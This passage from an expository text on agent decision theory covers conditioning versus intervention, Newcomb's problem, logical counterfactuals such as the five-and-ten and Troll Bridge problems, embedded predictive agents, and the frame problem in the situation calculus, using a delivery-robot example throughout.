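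Pearl also objected that the skiing example was too specialised, and that all true counterfactuals are useful, just as scientific knowledge is. Costello and McCarthy replied that they called a counterfactual useful when believing it could affect behaviour. The driver who overtook on a hill, for instance, can conclude that doing so is unsafe. They thought the claim about the first rifleman had no such use, because it would help neither the prisoner nor the designer of a firing squad.

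They conceded more on the technical question. They said the two approaches differed mainly in subject matter and presentation, and agreed that their theorem relating the two did not address where cartesian frames or causal mechanisms come from. Pearl had admitted that mechanisms have a drawback, since they require a special status for some sentences and a separate mechanism for each variable. An agent choosing an action has good reason to accept these requirements, because it can't tell which components to recalculate without knowing which ones are effects of the action.

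### Revising beliefs and updating them

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, logicians studying databases, drew a related distinction between two ways of adding a sentence to a body of beliefs. According to *Dynamics of Beliefs*, revision improves an agent's beliefs by taking in more reliable evidence, while update keeps them current when the world changes.

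Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two doors, east and west, is unlocked. If a guard tells it that the east door is unlocked, the robot revises its beliefs and concludes that the west door is locked. If the guard instead unlocks the east door, the robot should believe that the east door is unlocked, but the west door could be locked or unlocked, because it may already have been unlocked.

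In both cases the robot adds the sentence "the east door is unlocked". To revise, it looks for the situations where the sentence is true that are closest to its beliefs as a whole. To update, it takes each situation it considers possible and makes the smallest change that makes the sentence true. Updating therefore applies Stalnaker's rule to each situation separately.

An assumed action is normally more like the guard unlocking the door, which changes the world, than like his report, which gives evidence about it. But real events often do both, changing the world and giving evidence about its past. *A knowledge based framework for belief change* (1994) argued that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

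### Conditioning and intervention

With probabilities, the corresponding choice is between conditioning and intervention. To condition on an action x, the agent considers only the cases in which it does x:

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

To predict the result of an intervention, an agent uses a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It removes every arrow into the variable it wants to change, sets that variable to the new value, and recalculates whatever depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this procedure as surgery, and Pearl writes it as do(x).

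Suppose that z includes everything that influences both the action x and the outcome y, and that x does not influence z. The two calculations are then:

Conditioning: P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summing over the values of z

Intervention: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summing over the values of z

They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses the probability of z given the action. Intervention uses the probability that z had already.

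The delivery robot has a log of its last 100 days. Each day, a caretaker sent it a message about the door, and the robot followed the message. The messages were usually right.

| | Took short route | Took long route | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Door locked | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total days | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Today the caretaker is on holiday and there is no message. The robot hasn't seen the door, and the caretaker's absence has nothing to do with whether it is locked. The short route still takes 4 minutes with the door unlocked and 12 with it locked, and the long route takes 7.

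If the robot conditions on taking the short route, the probability that the door is unlocked is 54/58, or about 0.93. The expected time is:

(54/58 × 4) + (4/58 × 12) ≈ 4.6 minutes

If it intervenes, the probability stays at 0.60:

(0.60 × 4) + (0.40 × 12) = 7.2 minutes

So conditioning favours the short route and intervention favours the long one.

The first figure is an accurate average of the 58 short-route days, but it is misleading for today. The door was unlocked on most of those days because the message sent the robot the short way mainly when the door was unlocked, and that link between route and door is missing today. If the robot took the short route on 100 days like today, it should expect to find the door locked on about 40 of them. The 100 trips would take about 720 minutes in all, compared with 700 by the long route.

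The table also shows the difference. The robot conditions by discarding the 42 long-route days and calculating proportions from the rest. It intervenes by moving those 42 days to the short route and leaving the door as it was on each day, which gives 54 + 6 = 60 unlocked days and 4 + 36 = 40 locked ones. Lewis called this way of moving probability to the nearest worlds "imaging".

The two methods agree if the robot conditions on having no message, which it knew, as well as on taking the short route. Without a message, its choice is not evidence about the door, so the probability is 0.60. This is a good defence of conditioning. But the log contains no days without a message, so the robot can't get the 0.60 by counting such days and has to understand what the message did instead.

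Treating the action as an intervention requires that understanding too. The same 100 days of records could come from a building where the door usually unlocks itself when a robot approaches by the short route. The action would then influence the door, and 54/58 would be the right probability even under intervention. The robot can't tell from the log alone which building it is in.

An agent can treat its action as an intervention and still use evidence. If the caretaker did send a message today, the robot would first use it to form a belief about the door, and only then suppose that it takes one route or the other. This is why Pearl puts abduction, the step that updates beliefs using evidence, before action.

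### Newcomb's problem

In some cases the two methods still disagree after the agent has considered everything it knows. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right for 99% of players who take only the closed box and 99% of those who take both.

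| | Predicted closed box only | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses conditioning. If D(o) is the desirability of an outcome o, the value of an action x is Σ P(o | x) · D(o), summed over the outcomes. Counting desirability in dollars:

Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

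Both boxes: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000

Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, counts only the causal dependence of outcomes on the act. In the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the value of x is Σ P(x > o) · D(o), where x > o means "if I did x, o would result". The choice can't affect what is in the closed box, so let p be the player's probability that the million is there:

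Closed box only: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (p × $1,000,000) + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Lewis also held that Newcomb's problem shows that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. His version of such a theory divides the possibilities by how outcomes depend causally on the agent's actions, calculates an action's value under each possibility, and weights each value by the probability of that possibility. He thought that his version and several others were more alike than they appeared.

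According to the causal argument, the predictor has already finished, so the million is either in the closed box or not. Either way, a player who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got from the closed box alone. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both, whether or not the million was there.

Its opponents reply that people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. They ask why, if taking both is so rational, the players who do it aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper answered that irrational people will do well when a good predictor rewards them for being irrational. Most of those who took both boxes faced a closed box that was already empty, and nothing they could have done at that point would have filled it.

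The evidential argument is that a player should use their best information about what they will get. Someone who takes one box can be 99% confident of getting $1 million, and someone who takes both can be 99% confident of getting $1,000. Critics reply that this means choosing an action because it is evidence of a good outcome, even when it does nothing to cause that outcome. The robot would do the same if it took the short route because the door had usually been unlocked on days when it took that route.

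But the robot could correct its mistake by conditioning on the missing message. The player in Newcomb's problem may have no similar fact to condition on. If the predictor is right 99% of the time even about players who have examined their own motives, then the player's choice is still evidence about what is in the box. The robot's case shows that past frequencies can mislead an agent, but it doesn't settle what the player should do.

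A similar disagreement arises when two people who reason alike but cannot communicate play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Each player's choice is evidence about the other's but has no effect on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, conditional probabilities can therefore favour cooperating while causal probabilities favour not cooperating. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Some prefer to have the agent suppose that its own decision algorithm gives a different output, which in *Newcomb's Problem* would affect both the prediction and the choice.

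### What to hold fixed in a deterministic world

Causal decision theory has a further difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together fix everything that happens. Suppose someone chooses a and then considers what would have happened if they had not. Gallow lists four plausible claims:

1. No law of nature would have been violated.
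2. The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. Something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything that they jointly guarantee would have been true as well.

These claims can't all be right, because the same laws and initial conditions guarantee everything that actually happened, including the choice of a. Lewis gave up the first claim and accepted a small violation of law shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr gave up the second and accepted that the past would have been different all the way back. Giving up the third would mean that nothing depends on the choice, so every action would have the same value.

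Each of the first two answers leads to odd advice. Gallow adapts a pair of bets from Arif Ahmed. The person choosing between them is certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated. Bet a pays $10 if there is no violation and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no violation and $11 if there is one. It seems obvious that they should take bet a and collect $10.

Suppose they accept Lewis's answer. If they are going to take a, they will get $10, but if they had taken b instead, there would have been a violation and they would have got $11. If they are going to take b, they will get $1, but if they had taken a instead, there would have been a violation and they would have got nothing. Either way b looks better by $1, so causal decision theory recommends the bet that is certain to pay less. Dorr's answer leads to the same result if the bets are about the initial conditions.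 Some philosophers respond by changing causal decision theory. Others deny that these are genuine decisions, or distrust our judgements about such strange cases.

Gallow gives up the fourth claim. A person's choice has no causal influence on the laws or on the initial conditions, so he holds each of them fixed, but he does not allow us to combine them and infer that the person would have chosen a after all. Causal decision theory then recommends bet a both times. This answer is hard to reconcile with the robot's hypothetical contexts, where the robot can combine any of its assumptions. A context that contained the exact laws, the exact past and a different choice would be contradictory.

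The robot has no exact description of the universe, so it does not normally run into this problem. In its theory of routes and doors, as in the ski instructors' theory, the action is an input from outside. But the robot could run into the contradiction if it knew enough about its own program to work out which route it will take.

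## When the agent can work out its own choice in advance

If the delivery robot can work out from its own program that it will take the long route, leaving that belief out of the hypothetical context for the short route isn't enough. If the context still includes the program, the robot can derive the belief again and contradict the assumed action. If the robot leaves out the program too, it can no longer predict what other robots running the same program will do.

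*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she will make only one, so it isn't clear what it means for that choice to be better than the alternatives. If Emmy can prove that she will take action A, a claim about what would happen if she took B is a logical counterfactual, because it supposes something that logic already rules out.

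### Löb's theorem

The trouble is easiest to see in agents that choose by searching for proofs. Their proof system must be strong enough for arithmetic, as is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove.

Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

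If the system can prove "□P → P", then it can prove P.

The formula □P → P means that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only when it can already prove P, even though the claim seems modest.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. The system can check the proof of L, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with step 1, it can prove P.
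3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove "if L is provable, then P". That is equivalent to L, so L is provable.
5. The system can verify that L is provable, and by step 4 this implies P. So it has proved P.

Suppose an agent performs an action whenever it finds a proof that it will perform that action. The system can prove from the agent's program that if "the agent takes the long route" is provable, the agent takes the long route. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the agent takes the long route. The same argument works for any other action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the agent carries out the action whether it finds such a proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

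### The five-and-ten problem

A more sensible agent would compare what its actions lead to. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give it this program:

- Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
- If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take $5.
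- Otherwise, take $10.

The agent and the rest of the world are both programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The world program pays the agent whichever amount it takes, $5 or $10. If the agent's search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, even though we would expect the search to find no reason to take $5 and the agent to take $10 by default.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

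1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take $10. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if it takes $10, it gets $0" is true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true.
6. The system can follow steps 1 to 5, so it can prove "□P → P". By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
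7. The agent finds the proof of P and takes $5.

Everything the agent proves is true, and its reasoning is valid. "If I take $10, I get $0" is a spurious counterfactual, true only because the agent doesn't take $10. More study won't help, because the proof contains no error. Experience won't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen if it did.

### The wrong kind of "if"

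The flaw is using the material conditional to mean "what would happen if". For an action the agent doesn't take, "if I take it, I get $0" and "if I take it, I get $1,000,000" are both true. The agent can therefore use the material conditional to rank actions sensibly only while it can't prove which ones it won't take.

Stalnaker's conditional avoids this because its truth depends on what happens in the nearest possible world where the agent takes $10. But a deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact, so there is no logically possible world where the same program returns something else given the same inputs. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

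People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows they will take it can still ask what would happen if they took the $5, and may answer, "I'd have to be blind!" That answer is absurd but harmless because it concerns the $5, the worse option, whereas the agent in the proof has absurd beliefs about the better option.

### Actions with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't do x, then P(x) = 0. P(y | x) is P(x and y) divided by P(x), which is 0/0, so the expected value of x is undefined. This problem is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, where an agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If such an agent knows its own program and inputs, it should also know its own action.

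No real agent is certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail, but this uncertainty doesn't rule out the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95%. Giving an action a small probability lets the agent calculate an expected result for it, but doesn't make that expectation reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly because of the damage, whatever the right path is like, and keeps going left.

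Philosophers had already argued about whether agents should assign probabilities to their own present options. In the 1970s Wolfgang Spohn held that a model of a decision should not contain such probabilities. Isaac Levi defended a similar view with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. He held that if an agent is certain it won't do something, that action is no longer one of its options.

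One argument for their view is that bets don't measure an agent's beliefs about its own choices. If the robot thinks it is 70% likely to take the short route, 70 cents should be a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. But once it has the ticket, it can take the short route and collect the dollar, so the price it would pay doesn't measure what it expected to do before anyone offered the bet. Critics including James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek replied that bets are only one way to measure belief. Someone who has ordered tea every day for years can be nearly sure of ordering it again while still reading the menu. Agents also need probabilities for their future choices in order to plan, and it would be strange if they lost these probabilities at the moment of choosing.

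If Spohn and Levi are right, the agent can't calculate P(y | x) by dividing by P(x), because P(x) doesn't exist. Some philosophers, including Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic, so it can have a value even when P(x) is zero. This avoids dividing zero by zero, but the agent still needs another way to determine the value.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

One remedy is to prevent the agent from proving that it will avoid an action. Before comparing its options, the agent checks each one for a proof that it won't take it. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that option. Researchers call this the chicken rule. *Achilles Heels* describes the general strategy of being willing to defy a proof about one's own action as a form of diagonalisation, which means constructing something that differs from every prediction of it.

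The rule blocks the spurious proof. The system can prove from the payment program that taking $10 yields $10. If it could also prove that taking $10 yields $0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take $10. Under the rule, the agent would find this proof and take $10, making the spurious claim false. So step 4 of the argument fails, and the system can't prove "□P → P" in that way.

An agent with limited time might miss a proof, so theorists often study one with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent can use the oracle to find out whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can do. For simple problems, researchers can still calculate what such an agent would do by using provability logic, a modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that". This works because a computer can decide which sentences of this logic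 are theorems.

Modal UDT is a procedure of this kind, named after updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to. It starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the next best outcome, and so on. This order gives some protection against wrong predictions. If the agent proves "if I do x, I get y" and therefore does x, it does get y, provided the proof system proves only truths. So it can't prove that taking $5 yields $10, because it would then take $5 and get $5. It can prove that taking $10 yields $10, so it takes $10.

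But the procedure can miss a good outcome that it can't prove.

### Short proofs and long ones

Another remedy is to trust the shortest proof. "If I take $10, I get $10" follows directly from the payment program, so an agent that tries short proofs first will find it before the spurious one. But if we replace the payment program with a complicated one that always pays the same amounts, the direct proof becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it depends mainly on what the agent does when it finds a proof.

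Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if "if A, then B" has a short proof, and "if A, then not B" has a much longer proof or none, then B would really happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where this fails. An agent chooses between action 1, which yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2, which always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

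Mathematicians generally accept that PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the agent gets 10.
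4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, which contradicts step 1.

PA cannot prove that action 1 would yield anything other than 0, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would trivially succeed and action 1 would yield 0. So according to the conjecture, action 1 would really yield 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

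A similar counterexample works when the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. PA then proves both conditionals. The length of the misleading one's proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be too long for the agent to find.

*A Counterexample* calls the reasoning "causally backwards" because it infers from the action that the search succeeded, and from that draws conclusions about PA, even though the search causes the action. In a causal model, we would avoid this by cutting the arrows into the action, but nobody has a satisfactory equivalent for logical facts.

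### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the same backward reasoning defeats the chicken rule. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and gets 0 if it stays put. A troll will blow up the bridge as the agent crosses, for a loss of 10, if the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The system is in fact consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent follows three rules in order:

- If there is a proof that I don't cross, cross.
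- Otherwise, if there is a proof that crossing would lose 10, stay.
- Otherwise, cross.

Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it loses 10", and suppose Q is provable. If the agent crosses, the chicken rule must have made it cross, since otherwise the proof of Q would have stopped it. In that case, there is a proof that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can verify that this proof makes the agent cross, so it also proves that the agent crosses. The system is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and Q is true. Since the system can prove that Q is true if Q is provable, by Löb's theorem it can prove Q, and so the agent doesn't cross.

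The agent can't prove its own system consistent, but this doesn't justify refusing to cross, because crossing wouldn't make the system inconsistent. The agent treats crossing as evidence of a fault that would already have been there if it had stayed. Switching to probabilities doesn't automatically help, because conditioning on crossing can also raise the probability of the fault.

### Acting at random

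An agent can avoid being certain of its choice by occasionally picking an action at random, a method called epsilon-exploration. If it faces similar problems often enough, it can also learn from experience what each action leads to.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, in which an agent that becomes too sure it will take an action takes a different one.

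Even with unpredictable exploration, an agent learns only what happens when it acts at random, and the same action can have different results when it is deliberate. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or might not think a one-off lapse worth punishing. But an agent that steals as a matter of policy won't get the job. If the agent learns about theft only from its random thefts, it will overestimate how well deliberate theft would turn out.

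The agent can also make the opposite error. Suppose the troll now blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, but never when it crosses on purpose. The agent learns from its random crossings that crossing is dangerous, so it never crosses on purpose.

### Supposing a different output

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" In Newcomb's problem, an agent that does this takes only the closed box, provided the predictor works by calculating the same function.

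Functional decision theory also differs from conditioning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that conditions on smoking assigns a higher probability to cancer, so it avoids smoking. But a different output of the agent's function wouldn't change whether the agent has the lesion, so functional decision theory lets it smoke if it enjoys smoking.

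In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. By then, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, so causal and evidential reasoners would refuse, and a good predictor would leave them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so a good predictor would give them the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares count the better results in such cases in favour of functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Gibbard and Harper did about Newcomb's problem, that the driver is rewarding irrationality.

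The theory still relies on logical counterfactuals, because a fixed function has only one output for a given input and the agent has to suppose that it gives a different one. If the other robot in a corridor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, it seems clear that its output would change too, but it is less clear what to suppose about a program that is merely similar. One proposal is that the agent's "logical control" over other programs should fall as they become less like its own, but nobody has a general rule for how fast it should fall.

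Another approach is to suppose that the agent's program would have been different. If an agent with program A will go left, an agent that goes right in the same situation must have some other program, B. Supposing that the agent goes right is then logically coherent, and the spurious proof fails because it depends on the agent still having program A. However, an agent with a different program would probably have had different programmers, or at least a different history, and the rest of the world might differ too.

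This can lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent has played the five-and-ten game many times, and going left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine worlds in which someone built an agent that goes right even after all that experience. If 10% of these worlds offer enormous rewards, going right could look attractive for reasons unrelated to the game. In defence of the approach, it is at least as strange to imagine a program designed to maximise money choosing the smaller amount.

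We could also deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it decides, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it uses material conditionals while that uncertainty lasts. Once it knows its action, the conditionals about its other actions become trivially true and useless. On this view, two agents that know different amounts can disagree about whether a choice was good, and there is no neutral way to settle the disagreement. An agent that becomes certain too early can still be misled by a spurious counterfactual.

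### Leaving the agent's own reasoning out

Many of these problems disappear if the agent leaves its own reasoning out of its predictions. To evaluate taking $10, it replaces itself in its model with a tiny program that always takes $10. It does the same for $5. It can then easily prove that the first program gets $10 and the second gets $5. Neither proof involves what the agent itself will do, so the spurious argument can't arise.

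McCarthy and Hayes did much the same when they cut a machine's output lines and fed in any signal they liked. This method intervenes on the agent's own program, and it gives the right answer whenever the rest of the world responds only to what the agent does.

An agent that predicts the result of each action by modelling itself as a program that always takes that action can be wrong when others respond to how it decides. Suppose it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that reads the agent's code and cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on the opponent's own. Neither a program that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition, so the agent predicts that its opponent will defect whatever it does, and defects. If the agent had modelled itself as it really is, it might have had the opponent's cooperation.

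### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and makes the agent's own choices part of what it predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, each of which predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The paper's embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, which predict the agent's actions as well as its observations.

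The agent gives each universe λ a weight w, and uses the weighted mixture ρ to make predictions. When it takes an action a after a history h, it updates the weights:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

When the agent conditions on an action, it gives more weight to universes that made the action likely. The action therefore changes what the agent expects to observe next, even where it has no causal influence. To choose, the agent uses these updated predictions to calculate the expected reward of each policy it could follow.

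Conditioning on an action and intervening on it can lead to different choices, as when two copies of an agent play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent knows that its opponent is an exact copy, so in every universe it considers, both players do the same thing. An agent that conditions on its action therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that intervenes keeps a fixed probability p that the copy cooperates. It expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects.

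Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing conditioning. It allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks that defecting against a copy is rational. They argue more broadly that agents often resemble one another, because they share an origin or have found the same solution to a similar task, so an agent's own action is evidence about what others will do.

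They support this with a theorem about the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate. A universe in which two agents share code usually has a shorter description than one in which they are unrelated. They prove that under this prior, an agent's policy and its environment are never fully independent.

The paper's main result about prediction depends on the "grain of truth" assumption, which is that the agent gives positive weight to the universe it is actually in, including itself and any other agents predicting it. This is hard to arrange because adding one agent's policy to another's hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy, which then has to be added to the first agent's hypotheses, and so on. The paper constructs sets of hypotheses that already contain the agents reasoning with them. One construction uses reflective oracles, idealised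 devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Another uses a new idealised predictor called the reflective universal inductor.

A further assumption, the "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. This prevents the 0/0. The assumption holds if the agent's hypotheses include one completely random universe.

Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge with probability 1 to the true universe's probabilities. In repeated games, such agents eventually come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs and its observations don't contradict those beliefs. The idea draws partly on Spohn's later work, which allows for causal links between agents' decision processes.

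But convergence concerns what actually happens, and the agent also needs to predict what would happen if it took actions it never takes. Suppose the delivery robot makes the same trip every day and considers only two universes. In the first, which has a weight of 99%, the robot always takes the long route, and the trip takes 7 minutes. In the second, which has a weight of 1%, the robot chooses its route at random, and either route takes 4, 7 or 12 minutes with equal probability. In reality the door is always unlocked, so the short route would take 4 minutes.

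If the robot conditions on taking the short route, the first universe is ruled out because it never includes that action. Only the random universe is left, giving an expected time of (4 + 7 + 12)/3, or about 7.7 minutes. If the robot conditions on taking the long route, the first universe keeps nearly all the weight and the expected time is just over 7 minutes, so the robot takes the long route.

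Both assumptions hold here. The first universe correctly describes everything that happens, and the random one gives every history some probability. The robot becomes more and more certain that it will take the long route and that the trip will take 7 minutes, and it is right about both. It never finds out that the short route would have taken 4 minutes.

Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar trap for ordinary Bayesian agents, which can hold a dogmatic belief that departing from their current policy in any way would be disastrous. Agents with this belief never depart from the policy, so they never get the evidence that would correct the belief.

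## Working out what the action changes, with incomplete knowledge

Once the robot has assumed an action in a hypothetical context, it has to work out what that action would change. So far it has used ready-made rules, such as "if I take the short route and the door is unlocked, the trip takes 4 minutes". A robot that can combine many small actions needs more basic rules, because nobody can write down the result of every combination in advance.

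Suppose the building's managers give the robot an electronic key. Unlocking the door takes 1 minute, so the short route takes 5 minutes when the door is locked, compared with 7 minutes for the long route. The robot should be able to derive this from rules about keys, doors and driving.

### Preconditions and effects

A precondition is something that must be true for an agent to be able to perform an action. An effect is something the action makes true or false. In the situation calculus, the system of situations and results that McCarthy and Hayes developed, the rules for unlocking the door could be:

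Possible(unlock, s) ↔ AtDoor(s) ∧ HasKey(s)

Possible(unlock, s) → Unlocked(Result(unlock, s))

The robot can unlock the door exactly when it is at the door and has the key. If it can, the door is unlocked in the situation that results. Another rule covers driving through:

Possible(drive through, s) ↔ AtDoor(s) ∧ Unlocked(s)

Suppose the robot is at the locked door with its key, and considers unlocking the door and then driving through. It derives that the door will be unlocked after the first action. To drive through, it must also still be at the door, but none of these rules implies that it will be there after unlocking the door, so it cannot derive that it will get through.

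### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this difficulty while proving that one person could telephone another. They had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. We could help the robot in the same way:

AtDoor(s) → AtDoor(Result(unlock, s))

Logicians call this a frame axiom. The robot needs one for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that is up to 2,000 frame axioms. If each action changes three facts, there are 60 effects to describe and 1,940 frame axioms. Adding one more fact, such as whether the parcel is wet, could require another 20.

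In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter, building on work by several others, showed how to replace these statements with one axiom for each fact. His successor state axioms list everything that can make a fact true and everything that can make it false. For the door, provided that the action a is possible in s:

Unlocked(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock ∨ (Unlocked(s) ∧ a ≠ lock)

The door is unlocked after an action exactly when the action was unlocking it, or the door was already unlocked and the action was something other than locking it. The robot now needs 100 axioms like this one and 20 preconditions, plus the assumption that actions with different names are different actions.

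The robot can also use the axiom to answer questions about a sequence of actions efficiently. Suppose it has to predict whether the door will be unlocked after it picks up the parcel and then drives down the corridor. Driving neither locks nor unlocks the door, so the door will be unlocked after the drive if and only if it was unlocked after the robot picked up the parcel. Picking up the parcel doesn't affect the door either, so the question reduces to whether the door is unlocked now.

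But because of the words "exactly when", the axiom is true only if it covers everything that can lock or unlock the door. If a caretaker can also lock it, the axiom has to include his actions.

### The gun that unloads itself

Other researchers hoped to replace all the frame axioms with a single default, that a fact stays the same unless it is abnormal with respect to the action. The program would then assume as few abnormalities as possible, much as it does when it copies beliefs into a hypothetical context. In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University found a simple story in which this approach fails.

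Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a person who is alive at the start. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills the person. There is no rule about waiting. We would expect the person to die, but two stories fit the rules:

| | Load | Wait | Shoot | What fails to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected story | Gun becomes loaded | Gun stays loaded | Person dies | Being alive, during the shot |
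| Unwanted story | Gun becomes loaded | Gun becomes unloaded | Person survives | Being loaded, during the wait |

Each story contains one abnormality. In the unwanted story, the gun becomes unloaded for no known reason, but the person survives, which avoids the other abnormality, the person's death. Neither story has fewer abnormalities, so the program can't conclude that the person dies.

The robot would have the same trouble if it planned to unlock the door, pick up the parcel and drive through. In one story, the door stays unlocked and the robot's location changes. In the other, the door locks itself while the robot picks up the parcel, and the robot stays where it is. A program that only minimises abnormalities can't predict that the plan will work.

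One early fix was to prefer sequences of events in which changes happen as late as possible. Under this rule the gun stays loaded during the wait, but Henry Kautz pointed out that the rule gives strange answers about the past. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment.

Causal accounts, which Vladimir Lifschitz and Brian Haugh proposed in 1987, work better. The program keeps a list of which actions cause which changes, and a fact changes only if an action causes it to. The program makes this list as short as possible, instead of minimising the changes in a particular story. "Shooting a loaded gun causes death" stays on the list even in a story where the gun is empty, so unloading the gun doesn't shorten the list. "Waiting causes the gun to unload" would make the list longer, so the program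 leaves it out.

Successor state axioms give the same answer. If firing the gun empties it, they are:

Loaded(Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)

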